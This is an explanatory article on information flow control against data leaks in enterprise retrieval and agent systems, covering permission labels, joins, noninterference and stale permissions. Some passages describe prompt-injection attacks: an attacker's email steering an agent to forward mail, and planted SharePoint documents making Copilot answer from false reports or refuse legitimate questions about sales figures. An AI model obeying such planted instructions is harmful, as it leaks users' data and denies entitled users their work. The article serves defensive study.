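# Information flow control against data leaks in retrieval-augmented and multi-component AI systems

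## Retrieval systems, data leaks and information flow control

Information flow control (IFC) is a computer security method that labels data with who may read it, applies those labels to anything a program derives from the data, and blocks transfers that the labels don't allow. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely for military and government computers. It matters again because companies now let AI assistants answer questions from their internal documents. Such an assistant can often read far more than the person using it, and its answers are new text that doesn't carry the source files' permissions.

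Suppose a company has three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe. All three may read the staff handbook, but only Ben and Chloe may read the project plan, and only Ana and Chloe may read the salary review. Chloe asks the company's assistant whether the project can afford another engineer, and it replies with a paragraph that draws on both the plan and the review. Ben may not read this paragraph because it contains salary figures, and Ana may not because it describes the project. Only Chloe may read it, but no file permission records this, because the paragraph did not exist when the administrator set the permissions.

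### From document to answer

The assistant in this example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): it answers a query by first fetching relevant text from a store and giving that text to a language model. A model on its own knows nothing written after its training data ends, and nothing about a company's private files. RAG supplies both without retraining. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common tag for surveys in computer security.)

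Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cleans the documents and cuts them into chunks, the passages that the system will later retrieve. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists. The chunks and their embeddings go into a vector database, which searches by similarity and can also hold metadata about each chunk. The salary review, which was one file with one set of permissions, is now stored as separate passages alongside passages from the handbook.

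Retrieval starts when Ben types a question, such as what the project spends on staff. The system turns the question into an embedding, compares it with the stored ones, and takes the *k* closest chunks, where the developer chooses *k*. This comparison doesn't take into account whether Ben is allowed to read a chunk. The salary review, which he isn't allowed to read, is likely to be among the best matches for a question about staff costs.

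In the generation stage, the software puts the retrieved chunks, the question and some standing instructions into one prompt, and the model writes an answer from the prompt and from what it learned in training. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a further step, a compliance check on the response before the system returns it to the user. If the retrieved chunks contain salary figures, the model has already had them in its prompt by then, and a paraphrase of them may look like any other sentence about budgets.

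A larger assistant may combine several models, databases and software tools. Another survey, *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), calls such an application a compound AI system. In the pipeline it describes, one stage refines the user's query, an agent model fetches knowledge and drafts a response, specialised "expert" models fill in information, and other components check facts and compliance before anything reaches the user. Salary data passes through all of these components, as well as the software frameworks, libraries and hardware (processors, memory and network) they run on. Bodea and colleagues found that leakage can begin at many points along a RAG pipeline, and that the starting point determines where a protection belongs. For instance, if the search needs personal details to find the right chunks, a company has to protect those details after retrieval instead of stripping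 them from the database.

Tools change the risk of leaks more than extra models do. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. The model receives the conversation so far and produces either a final reply or a request to call a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a message. The surrounding software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model produces a final reply. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which tool to call next. A plain RAG system returns its text to the person who asked, but an agent with an email tool can send the same text to any address, and an agent with memory (notes saved from one conversation for use in later ones) can repeat it weeks later.

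### The confused deputy

The company already has access control, meaning rules on who may open an item. If Ben tries to open the salary review, the file server blocks him. But when Ben asks the assistant about it, the assistant opens the file using its own permissions, which cover everything that any employee might ask about.

Security engineers have for decades called this pattern the confused deputy, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and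 the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Nothing in that sequence malfunctioned. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", since it held some authority from the user who ran it and some from the operators who installed it. It had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy argued that having the compiler check for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the billing file was not the only sensitive file in its directory and a user might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy favoured using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

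RoyChowdhury and colleagues applied the idea to company assistants, using Copilot for Microsoft 365 as their case study. Such an assistant needs read permission to retrieve users' data, and write permission if it edits documents or automates routine work. Someone who lacks a permission can then try to get the assistant to use its own. The mechanism is the same as in Hardy's example, although Hardy's user destroyed data and Ben would be reading it.

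One fix is to let the assistant retrieve only what the person asking may open. That deals with Ben's question about staff costs but not with Chloe's paragraph. Chloe may read both sources, so every check passes, and the finished text can then go into a shared folder where Ben will find it. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, had already observed that most access control governs the immediate opening of an object but not where the information can go next. Denning treated the right to access information and the right to disseminate it as separate, and concluded that a practical system needs controls on both.

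With language models, the confusion can also come from the documents. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Costa and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward other mail. If the agent follows it, data flows from the employee's mailbox, through the agent's email tool, to an outside address. The employee was allowed to read the mailbox and the agent was allowed to send email, so a system that checks only those two permissions would not detect the leak.

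### Labels, order and join

Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) was an early formal treatment from the MITRE Corporation, a US Air Force contractor. It modelled a computer as a set of subjects (running programs that act for users) and objects (files, data and other programs). Each subject and object had a classification from an ordered scale and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. Bell and LaPadula defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, either because the clearance was too low or because the need to know was missing.

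Controlling reads alone does not prevent all leaks, because a program with a high clearance can legitimately open a secret file and then copy its contents into a file at a lower level. Bell (1974) explained in *Secure Computer Systems*, a later report in the same series, that a system should prevent this because the contents of the lower file would no longer match its recorded level, and the system would from then on base its decisions on false information. The resulting rule is called the \*-property. Roughly, a program working at a given level may read objects at or below that level and add information only to objects at or above it.

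Denning generalised the scheme beyond military ranks. In her model every object has a security class, which is what later work calls a label. A flow relation, written →, states which classes may pass information to which others, and a class-combining operator, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from objects with labels *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and wants to store it in an object with label *B*, the system must establish that

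*A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*.

Denning then argued that, under mild assumptions, any consistent scheme of this kind forms a lattice, an ordering in which every two labels have a lowest label at or above both, called their join. The argument is that a consistent scheme cannot forbid a flow that a program could achieve indirectly. If a scheme let data go from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, but not from *A* to *C*, the last prohibition would have no effect, because a program could send the data through *B*. Similarly, if the sum of two numbers could go somewhere that one of the numbers could not, a program could set the other number to zero and send the sum, which would equal the restricted number.

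For company documents the most natural label is the set of people who may read an item. Costa and colleagues use such sets, and the join is then their intersection, since a text derived from two sources may go only to people who could have read both:

{Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ana, Chloe} = {Chloe}.

| Text drawn from | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Handbook | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| Project plan | Ben, Chloe |
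| Salary review | Ana, Chloe |
| Handbook and project plan | Ben, Chloe |
| Project plan and salary review | Chloe |
| All three documents | Chloe |

With three people, there are eight possible labels, each a set of allowed readers, from "everyone" at the bottom of the lattice to "no one" at the top. Data may move to a folder, a channel or an inbox only if everyone who can read that destination is also allowed to read the data. The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that still meets the restrictions on both sources. Labeling Chloe's paragraph "no one" would also have been safe, but nobody could then have read it.

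A join can remove permitted readers but cannot add any. If the assistant mixed Chloe's paragraph with a memo that only Ana and Ben may read, no one would be allowed to read the result. This build-up of restrictions, called label creep, is the standard practical complaint against IFC.

The same mechanism can track whether a source is trusted. Each piece of data carries an integrity label of "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived even partly from an untrusted source becomes untrusted. In the mailbox case, the attacker's email would make the agent's whole conversation untrusted, and a policy could then forbid the agent from sending mail based on that conversation.

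### What the labels should guarantee

Denning also described implicit flows, which are harder to spot than copying. In these, information gets out through what a program does or fails to do. In her example, a line of code sets *b* to zero if *a* is zero. If *b* starts as a nonzero value, anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never runs. An assistant can leak information in much the same way. If Ben asks about next year's staffing and the assistant replies that the relevant passage of the salary review is restricted, the reply quotes nothing from the review, but Ben now knows that it has a passage on the subject.

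*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a mathematical definition of noninterference, in which one group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's actions do not affect what the second group can see. Applied to documents, noninterference means that data a user may not read cannot affect what that user sees. If Ben may not read the salary review, he should get the same reply to his question whether the review is in the database, has changed since yesterday, or was never written. The paper's own example includes a file whose existence is hidden. Whatever other users do to the file, the shielded user is always told that it does not exist.

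Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive for their purposes, because it would in effect forbid an agent that had read anything confidential from making any further tool call with publicly visible effects. They settled for explicit secrecy, which prevents direct copying of secrets but still lets an observer draw conclusions from which actions the agent took. Noninterference also has a limit, because Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which someone infers forbidden information from permitted information. If the handbook lists the salary for each grade and the project plan lists each engineer's grade, Ben can work out his colleagues' pay without reading the salary review, and the labels do not prevent this.

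Strict enforcement also blocks disclosures that everybody wants. Chloe will presumably need to tell Ben whether he can hire the engineer, and the answer depends on the salary review. IFC systems therefore need declassification, which deliberately and with authorisation widens who may read something. Bell's report contains an early related idea. It exempts "trustworthy" subjects from the \*-property once someone has demonstrated that they will not mix information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to let any subsystem act outside the rules. They preferred to write the permitted release into the policy itself and then verify that the system followed it. In the company's case, Bell's approach would mean exempting the assistant from the label checks, while Goguen and Meseguer's would mean allowing one specific disclosure, a yes or no to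 Ben about the hire, with the approval of someone who has authority over the salary review. The second approach is safer with a language model because its good behaviour is hard to demonstrate in advance.

### Three different leaks

People use the word "leak" for several different failures in these systems, and a defence against one may give no protection against the others.

A retrieval system can show users information they aren't allowed to read. For example, Ben asks about staff costs, and the answer includes figures from a salary review he has no access to. The system can prevent this by keeping the review's chunks out of Ben's prompt, so it is very important when the system checks permissions.

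Data that a user is allowed to read may also go to the wrong recipient. Suppose Chloe receives a paragraph she is allowed to read, and the agent then posts it to a channel that Ben follows, or a prompt injection makes the agent send it outside the company. Checking Chloe's right to read the sources cannot detect this. The system has to track the paragraph's label, {Chloe}, and compare it with the list of recipients.

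An attacker may also bypass the checks, for example by copying the vector database from its disk or by using a flaw in a software library to read the memory of the machine that runs the model. The code that enforces the labels then never runs, even if all the labels are correct. Banerjee and colleagues sort attackers by how much access they have. At one end is a remote user who can only send queries, and at the other is someone with physical possession of the hardware.

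Their survey also proposes using information flow control (IFC) against data leaks in retrieval systems. They would tag confidential entries in vector databases, use ownership and permission metadata to control access to each entry, and enforce the restrictions early in the pipeline. They would also extend IFC beyond algorithms to system software and hardware, because they think current IFC methods overlook attacks there.

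The proposal is a single paragraph in a list of research directions. Four of its authors had also worked on *ConfusedPilot*, which appeared earlier the same year and was more pessimistic about IFC. In it, RoyChowdhury and colleagues wrote that the overhead of managing labels was keeping IFC systems out of practical use.

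## Attaching ownership and permission labels to stored documents

Most labels in a retrieval system are copies. For example, a file server holds the original permissions for a salary review, and the vector database holds whatever the indexing software copied from that server. If the copy is incomplete or out of date, or if the original was wrong, every later check will enforce the wrong rule.

The review starts in a folder on the company's file share. A program called an indexer, which usually runs on a schedule, turns it into chunks and embeddings. The file may have no permissions of its own, because a document on a file share normally inherits them from its folder, and the folder from the site above it. The chunks are stored outside that hierarchy, so the indexer has to work out who can open the file and store that list in each chunk's record. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search,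 a commercial retrieval service, describes this step for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. The indexer collects user and group identifiers at each level, from the site down to the file, and computes one effective list.

### The chunk record

The record for one chunk of the salary review might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk and parent document | Chunk 7 of the salary review | Finds every chunk when the file changes or disappears |
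| Text and embedding | A passage on engineers' pay, with its list of numbers | Search, and the model's prompt |
| Owner | Ana | Names the person who can change the label or approve a disclosure |
| Permitted readers | User IDs of Ana and Chloe | Comparison with the person asking |
| Sensitivity class | Confidential | Handling rules for all readers, such as no external email |
| Source trust | Trusted | Limits what an agent may do after reading the text |
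| Version | 4 | Shows which edit of the file the text came from |
| Last permission check | 1 December 2026, 09:00 | Shows how old the copied permissions are |

The database should identify each document's permitted readers by permanent IDs. Microsoft tells developers to use the object IDs from its user directory instead of email addresses, because the IDs stay the same when a user's other details change. If the database stored addresses, a new employee who was given a former employee's address would also get that person's access.

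Reader lists also contain groups, so the system must determine who belongs to each one. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes an Amazon service that identifies a user's groups from membership data it collected earlier, so someone who has left a group could still count as a member until the next collection. Azure AI Search can instead look up SharePoint group membership when the query arrives.

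A sensitivity class can't replace the list of readers, because the project plan and the salary review might both be "Confidential" even though Ben may read one and Ana the other. In an early proposal for company assistants, *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024), Özgür and Uygun gave each document a set of allowed roles and exactly one clearance level on NATO's scale, and a user had to satisfy both. Bell and LaPadula combined rank and need to know in a similar way in 1973.

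Source trust is separate again, since an email from a stranger may be private to Chloe and still deserve no trust.

The link to the parent document is most useful when somebody has to remove data. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of malicious documents in vector databases, compared three ways of withdrawing them. All three caught every malicious record in the test, but collateral removal was about 83% for withdrawing everything from the same source, about 43% for withdrawing the same import batch, and zero for tracing the exact items.

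### How labels pass to derived data

A chunk should initially have the same label as the document it came from. Microsoft warns that every chunk needs its own permission fields, because the search filter checks each record separately. If the index holds only chunks, not whole documents, the usual settings for copying permissions have no effect, and the lists of permitted readers stay empty until the developer maps the fields onto the chunks another way.

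It is safer for each chunk to inherit its document's label than to be labelled by its own content, because a program that reads one chunk at a time may miss what makes the text sensitive. In the salary review, a chunk from the middle might be a column of numbers that means nothing without its heading. Some US diplomatic cables do have a classification letter at the start of each paragraph, but an official who knew the whole cable chose those letters. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, noticed that the sensitive material in such cables tended to sit near the beginning and the end, with background in between. The owner can loosen a chunk's inherited label where that makes sense, for example if the salary review begins with a timetable that Ben could safely read.

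An embedding needs the same label as its source text, since an attacker can recover some of that text from the embedding. A summary needs the join of the labels on everything the software read to write it, including files the summary doesn't visibly quote.

Merged records need more care. If the indexer combines an engineer's role from the project plan with the same engineer's pay from the salary review, only Chloe, who may read both documents, may read the result. But if both documents contain an identical paragraph about holidays and the indexer stores it once to save space, the union of the two reader lists is correct, because anyone who may read either document may already read that paragraph. The intersection would be needlessly strict. Keeping two records avoids the problem but uses some extra storage.

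Commercial products already pass labels on, but not always by computing a join. According to Microsoft, when Microsoft 365 Copilot creates content from labelled items, the new content takes the highest-priority label and its protection settings. This works when labels form a single ranking, such as General, Confidential and Highly Confidential, but fails when reader lists only partly overlap. For example, the company might protect the plan with a label limited to Ben and Chloe, and the review with a higher-priority label limited to Ana and Chloe. Chloe's paragraph about the new engineer would then inherit the review's label, and Ana could read what it says about the project.

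Microsoft also lists cases in which Copilot does not pass labels on:

- A label on a whole site or team does not reach the items inside it. If a team carries the label "Confidential", a summary of its channel messages shows no label.
- A label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so an answer based only on those details has no label.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that it reaches through plugins and connectors to outside sources.

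If Copilot cannot apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination file is read-only, it fails safely by not adding the text. Channel Agent, a related assistant that answers questions in group channels, has a more serious gap. It checks the permissions of the person who asks but not of everyone else in the channel. It warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent off. But if Chloe asks it about salaries in a channel that Ben follows, correct labels on the source documents will not stop him from reading the answer.

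### Where labels come from

Existing file permissions are the easiest source of labels. They already cover every file, and people notice quickly when they can't open something they need. However, permissions record who can open a file, not what its owner intended, and an indexer may not copy them completely. For example, the Azure AI Search preview that Microsoft documented in 2026 does not support organisation-wide sharing links or guest access, which hides documents from people who should see them. It also ignores certain SharePoint policies on user access, which could expose documents to people who should not see them.

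An author or reviewer applies a manual sensitivity label by choosing a class such as "Confidential" from a menu. Such labels can express rules that ordinary permissions cannot. In Microsoft's system, for example, a label that applies encryption can let a person view a document but not copy text from it. Copilot will then give that person a link to the document but no summary. This is a limited version of Denning's distinction between reading information and passing it on.

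Manual labels work only if people apply them and software enforces them. John reported in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) that Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to prevent it. Microsoft said it had addressed the error.

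The third option is automatic classification, the only one with good measurements. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on 16,000 US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, each classified by a government official. The paper reduces the seven official classes to two, sensitive and non-sensitive. The best model, a version of the language model BERT, found 86.66% of the 8,387 sensitive cables and missed about 1,100. Its precision of 92.21% implies that it also flagged roughly 8% of the non-sensitive ones.

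Long cables are part of the difficulty because the models read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The typical sensitive cable had 276 words and the typical harmless one 64, so longer cables were more likely both to be sensitive and to have the evidence cut off. In their follow-up, Zainab and colleagues built a system that reads the beginning and end of each cable and compares its verdict with that of a second model covering the full text. It found 93.54% of the sensitive cables but missed more than 500. Both papers treat the officials' labels as correct. They describe human reviewers as inconsistent but do not measure how often two reviewers disagree.

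False alarms matter too, because they restrict harmless data and make label creep worse. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested several models on 1,000 synthetic documents, 250 of them safe. Dobrovolskyi's model, trained for the task, wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe documents, while four commercial models from 2025, given only a prompt, flagged between 22.4% and 63.2%. The comparison favours the trained model, since it had learned these categories and the test deliberately included safe documents that looked dangerous. On 500 documents from public datasets, the gap in overall accuracy was much smaller, with the trained model at 93.8% and the best commercial model tested there at 86.4%. A set of 48 text patterns, like those many data-loss tools use to find card numbers and passwords, found none of the 100 confidential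 documents.

The answer key had errors. Two people relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels. They concluded that the key was wrong on 15 of the 25 documents where the trained model disagreed with it. A published accuracy figure for this kind of task could easily be off by several percentage points.

Even a perfect classifier would only flag the salary review as sensitive, not determine that Ana may read it and Ben may not. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, notes that leakage quickly returns when a system has to infer permissions from natural language or works with imperfect metadata. A reasonable approach is to take read permissions from the file system and use a classifier only to tighten them. If the classifier finds salary figures in a file that everybody may read, the indexer can hold the file back until its owner has reviewed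 it. Classifying a file as harmless gives nobody new access, so a miss leaves the existing permissions in force, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of the owner's time.

### Why labels stay out of the text

The cable study also shows why a marking inside a document is a poor label. Zainab and colleagues got 99.0% accuracy from a simple word-counting classifier before cleaning the data. Accuracy fell to 86.26% after they removed classification markings, including the paragraph letters and phrases stating that a cable was secret. The classifier had mostly learned to find the markings, so it would have been much less useful on a sensitive document whose author had forgotten to add them.

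A marking can also be false. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested this on Copilot in 2024, using a SharePoint drive filled with documents generated from HotpotQA, a public question-answering dataset. They acted as an employee who can create and share files but has no rights over anyone else's. In their example, a saleswoman plants a false sales report beside the real one. The false figures alone achieved little, because Copilot reported both sets of figures with links to both files, so a reader could see the conflict. When the false report also contained sentences addressed to the assistant, Copilot answered from that report alone or left out the link to it.

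In a third version, the planted report included a statement that its contents were confidential. Copilot refused to answer questions about the sales figures, even though the real report contained no such statement and the person asking was entitled to read it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that the model applied the claim to all the retrieved text in its prompt. The refusals began 284 seconds after they added one such document to 100 genuine ones, and 712 seconds after they added 50 to a set of 500. The attacker gained no secrets, but could stop an executive from using the assistant on any topic the attacker wrote about.

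A label in a separate field would have affected one record. The saleswoman would also have been unable to change it, since permission to edit a document's text need not include permission to edit its label. If text could set labels, an author could remove restrictions as easily as add them.

Some retrieval systems deliberately mix metadata into the text. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes adding a short header with the company, form type, section and year to each chunk before embedding it. This can be sensible for descriptive details, because a question about a particular company should match that company's documents. It would be useless for permissions, because a reader list inside an embedding only changes the similarity score slightly and doesn't block unauthorized readers. In Azure AI Search, developers can instead store the reader list in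 a separate field that is filterable but not retrievable, so the search engine can filter by the list but never returns it with the results.

The labels then don't reach the model, so the surrounding software has to apply them. It doesn't do this reliably. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that none of five memory systems for agents withheld revoked entries in every case.

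### Stale labels

Even an exact copy becomes inaccurate when the original changes. In the same 2024 experiments, RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot kept using deleted information by asking it the same question until the answer changed. The contents of a genuine document kept appearing for about 164 seconds after they deleted the document, and for about 183 seconds when they removed only the relevant text. For the false documents they had planted, the delays were about 42 and 74 seconds. Copilot searched an index that it refreshed periodically, and its compliance check did not test whether the source still existed.

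Three minutes is long enough for an assistant to answer a question. The paper also describes an owner who shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it. Nothing has leaked from the file server, but if the indexer ran before the withdrawal, the assistant may keep using the mistaken permission. RoyChowdhury and colleagues did not report timings for this case because their measurements covered deleted content, not changed permissions.

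Later evidence suggests that the delay can be much longer in other products. According to Microsoft's 2026 documentation, Azure AI Search picks up changes to a file's own permissions the next time the indexer runs successfully, but it does not automatically pick up changes to permissions the file inherits from a folder, library or site. If the company removes Ben from the project folder, the chunks of the project plan will still list him as a reader until an administrator requests a refresh. Earlier preview versions recorded permissions only when they first indexed a file. For companies that need the full SharePoint permission model, Microsoft recommends a different setup that queries SharePoint directly and leaves the permissions there. Microsoft also warns of a possible delay before the indexer picks up a changed sensitivity label.

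The database can also take time to apply a new label. In the *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tests, the software marked a record as hidden in Milvus Lite, a small version of a widely used vector database, and immediately searched for it. Between 29% and 48% of searches still returned the record when the database applied the filter inside its index, but none did when the software checked the results after the search.

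Deletion may also leave data on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, another vector database. Ordinary queries no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file, where no label check applies.

A company can partly control this by recording when each chunk's permissions were last checked. The system can then refuse to use a chunk if its permissions haven't been confirmed within, say, the past hour, or check them with the file server again before using it. A shorter limit means more requests to the file server and slower answers. Each check also has to compute the effective permissions, including those inherited from folders, or the label may still be wrong despite its recent date.

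### Accurate copies of wrong permissions

If someone saved the salary review in a folder open to all staff, even a flawless indexer would label it {Ana, Ben, Chloe}, and every check would pass when Ben asked about pay. Security staff call this oversharing. The problem is older than AI, but it matters more with an assistant because Ben no longer has to know that the file exists or where it is.

In the sketch in the title of John's December 2026 article, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job is about to end. The story is fiction, but Michael Bargury of Zenity, a startup that sells security for AI agents, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, and also names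 oversharing as one of the most common risks when companies introduce it. The usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. The survey was run by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365. Of the organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365, 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions. SharePoint sites were open to all staff at 41%, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Syskit profits if companies worry about permissions, and some sites, such as one holding the staff handbook, are properly open to all staff. Those points do less to explain why only 4% of respondents could produce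 a full access report for an auditor within an hour, when 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment.

Storing both a sensitivity class and a reader list helps to find such errors, because a chunk that is marked "Confidential" but open to all staff is probably mislabelled in one of the two fields. The indexer can exclude the chunk and prompt the file's owner to identify the wrong label. This requires an owner, though, and 47% of respondents in the Syskit survey named teams, groups and sites without one as a key concern.

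## Keeping unauthorised data from affecting an answer

Correct labels protect data only if the assistant follows a rule about which documents it may use for which people. The strictest rule is noninterference, under which data that a user may not read has no effect on the answer. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) adapts Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition of noninterference to machine learning and uses it to compare four ways of building an assistant.

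### What a group may use

In their model, each item d in a dataset D has a label ℓ(d), the set of people who may read it. A query comes from a group U, which can be one person or everyone in a shared chat. The group may use only the items that every member may read:

D_U = {d in D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}.

Suppose Ana and Ben open a chat with the assistant. Ana alone could use the handbook and the salary review, and Ben alone could use the handbook and the project plan. Both of them will see the reply, so the assistant may use only the handbook. Wutschitz and colleagues state the general fact as a lemma. When two groups U and V merge, they may use only what both could use before:

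D_{U ∪ V} = D_U ∩ D_V.

Adding a person to a chat therefore never gives the assistant more documents to draw on. If Ana asks in the chat what engineers earn, the assistant has to answer from the handbook, although it would give her the figure in private. She can still ask privately and then tell Ben, but disclosing the figure is then her own decision.

This rule is consistent with the join from the first section. Every item in D_U has a reader set that contains all of U, so the join of those sets also contains U, and everyone in the chat may read the result.

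### The proof and its assumptions

Wutschitz and colleagues treat the assistant as a function f(x, D, U) that takes a query, a dataset and a group. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the function's output is a probability distribution over answers. Noninterference requires that, for any two datasets D and E with D_U = E_U, any query x and any set of answers S,

Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, E, U) ∈ S].

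For Ana and Ben, D could be the company's real documents and E the same documents with every salary doubled.

Now suppose the model receives only the query and the permitted items, so that f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U) for some fixed procedure g. If D_U = E_U, then

f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U) = g(x, E_U) = f(x, E, U),

where "=" between outputs means that they have the same distribution. That completes the proof. It doesn't rely on the model behaving well. A prompt injection in the handbook could make the model give Ana and Ben a wrong answer, but not one that depends on the salary review.

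The hard part is making sure that g really is fixed and really does receive only D_U. In practice, this requires several things:

- The labels must be correct and current. Wutschitz and colleagues assume that label changes take effect instantly, which the delays in the previous section show is not true of real products.
- The model's weights must not depend on hidden data. If the company fine-tuned the model on the salary review (that is, trained it further on that text), editing the review and retraining would change g.
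- The search index must return the same permitted chunks whatever else is in the database. Keyword search often gives more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, so hidden documents can change the ranking. The way a vector index applies its permission filter can cause a similar problem.
- Caches must respect permissions. An assistant that saves money by reusing answers could give Ben one that it wrote for Chloe.

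The definition covers the content of an answer but not how long it takes to arrive. It also holds the query fixed, so it does not cover a salary that Ana pastes into the chat herself.

### Four designs compared

The simplest of the four designs is a public model that never sees company documents. It satisfies noninterference but knows nothing about the company.

The second design fine-tunes a separate copy of the public model for each group, on only that group's D_U. This also satisfies noninterference, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of employees. Three employees can form seven groups, and twenty can form more than a million.

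Retrieval, the third design, leaves the public model unchanged and searches D_U when a query arrives. One model can then serve every group.

The fourth design fine-tunes one shared model on everything, with differential privacy to limit what it reveals. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single person's data can change the result much. If D and E differ only in one person's data, then for any set of outcomes S,

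Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[f(E) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ allows a small additional change in probability. If δ is zero, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. According to Wutschitz and colleagues, only values of ε up to 1 are meaningful in theory, although values up to 10 have reduced the success of attacks in practice. If ε and δ are both zero, the guarantee is equivalent to noninterference, provided that people may read the data they contribute, but the model then learns nothing from the private documents.

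Differential privacy is a poor match for file permissions because it protects the people who contribute data, whereas a reader set restricts the people who receive it. If ten employees mention the same confidential budget in their emails, removing one person's emails hardly hides it, and the guarantee for all ten together is much weaker, with an ε about ten times as large. Everyone also gets the same model, so Chloe gains no more from the salary review than Ben does. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore treat this kind of training as declassification, since someone has to decide that the noisy model is safe for everyone. The training can also reduce accuracy. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 at an ε of 8 reduced accuracy by between 1% and 40%.

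To compare usefulness, Wutschitz and colleagues needed documents with realistic overlapping permissions. They used 39,708 journal articles from Elsevier and a larger set from the preprint server arXiv, and assumed that authors could read only the articles they had written. They gave GPT-3 the start of an abstract and had it predict the rest. The test sets contained about 1,926 Elsevier abstracts and 50,019 from arXiv.

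The table gives perplexity when the model saw the first 10% of each abstract. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the actual text, so lower is better.

| Design | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| Shared model fine-tuned on all articles, without noise | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Retrieval from all the authors' joint articles | 8.60 | 7.82 |
| Retrieval from their other joint articles only | 9.71 | 10.6 |
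| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 11.2 | 13.2 |

Retrieval did best, but the third row overstates its benefit because the model could search the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting. In the fourth row, which is closer to someone writing a new document, retrieval reduced perplexity by 11% on Elsevier and 16% on arXiv compared with the public model.

The comparison with differential privacy is weak. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support differentially private training, so Wutschitz and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as an upper limit on how well a private model could do. On the arXiv data, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model without fine-tuning, so its score is not a reliable upper limit. The training method was probably a poor fit for the task, since the service required them to train the model to predict the next sentence.

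They tested a separate model for each group of authors on only 50 abstracts from each dataset because of the expense. The separate models had a perplexity of 8.50 on Elsevier and 10.6 on arXiv, compared with 8.42 and 8.45 for retrieval from the same documents. This suggests that a company loses little by choosing retrieval over separate models, but 50 abstracts per dataset and one old model are too little evidence to be sure.

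Wutschitz and colleagues did not measure the burden of a permission change, but it clearly differs a lot between the three approaches. If Ben loses access to the project plan, a retrieval system needs only a new reader list. With one model per group, the company has to replace two of its seven models, Ben's own and the one for Ben and Chloe. With differential privacy, the company can't remove access for Ben alone, because everyone uses the same model weights. Retraining that model on the remaining data also adds to the total ε, and once that reaches the company's limit, the old data can't be used again.

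### Separate experts inside one model

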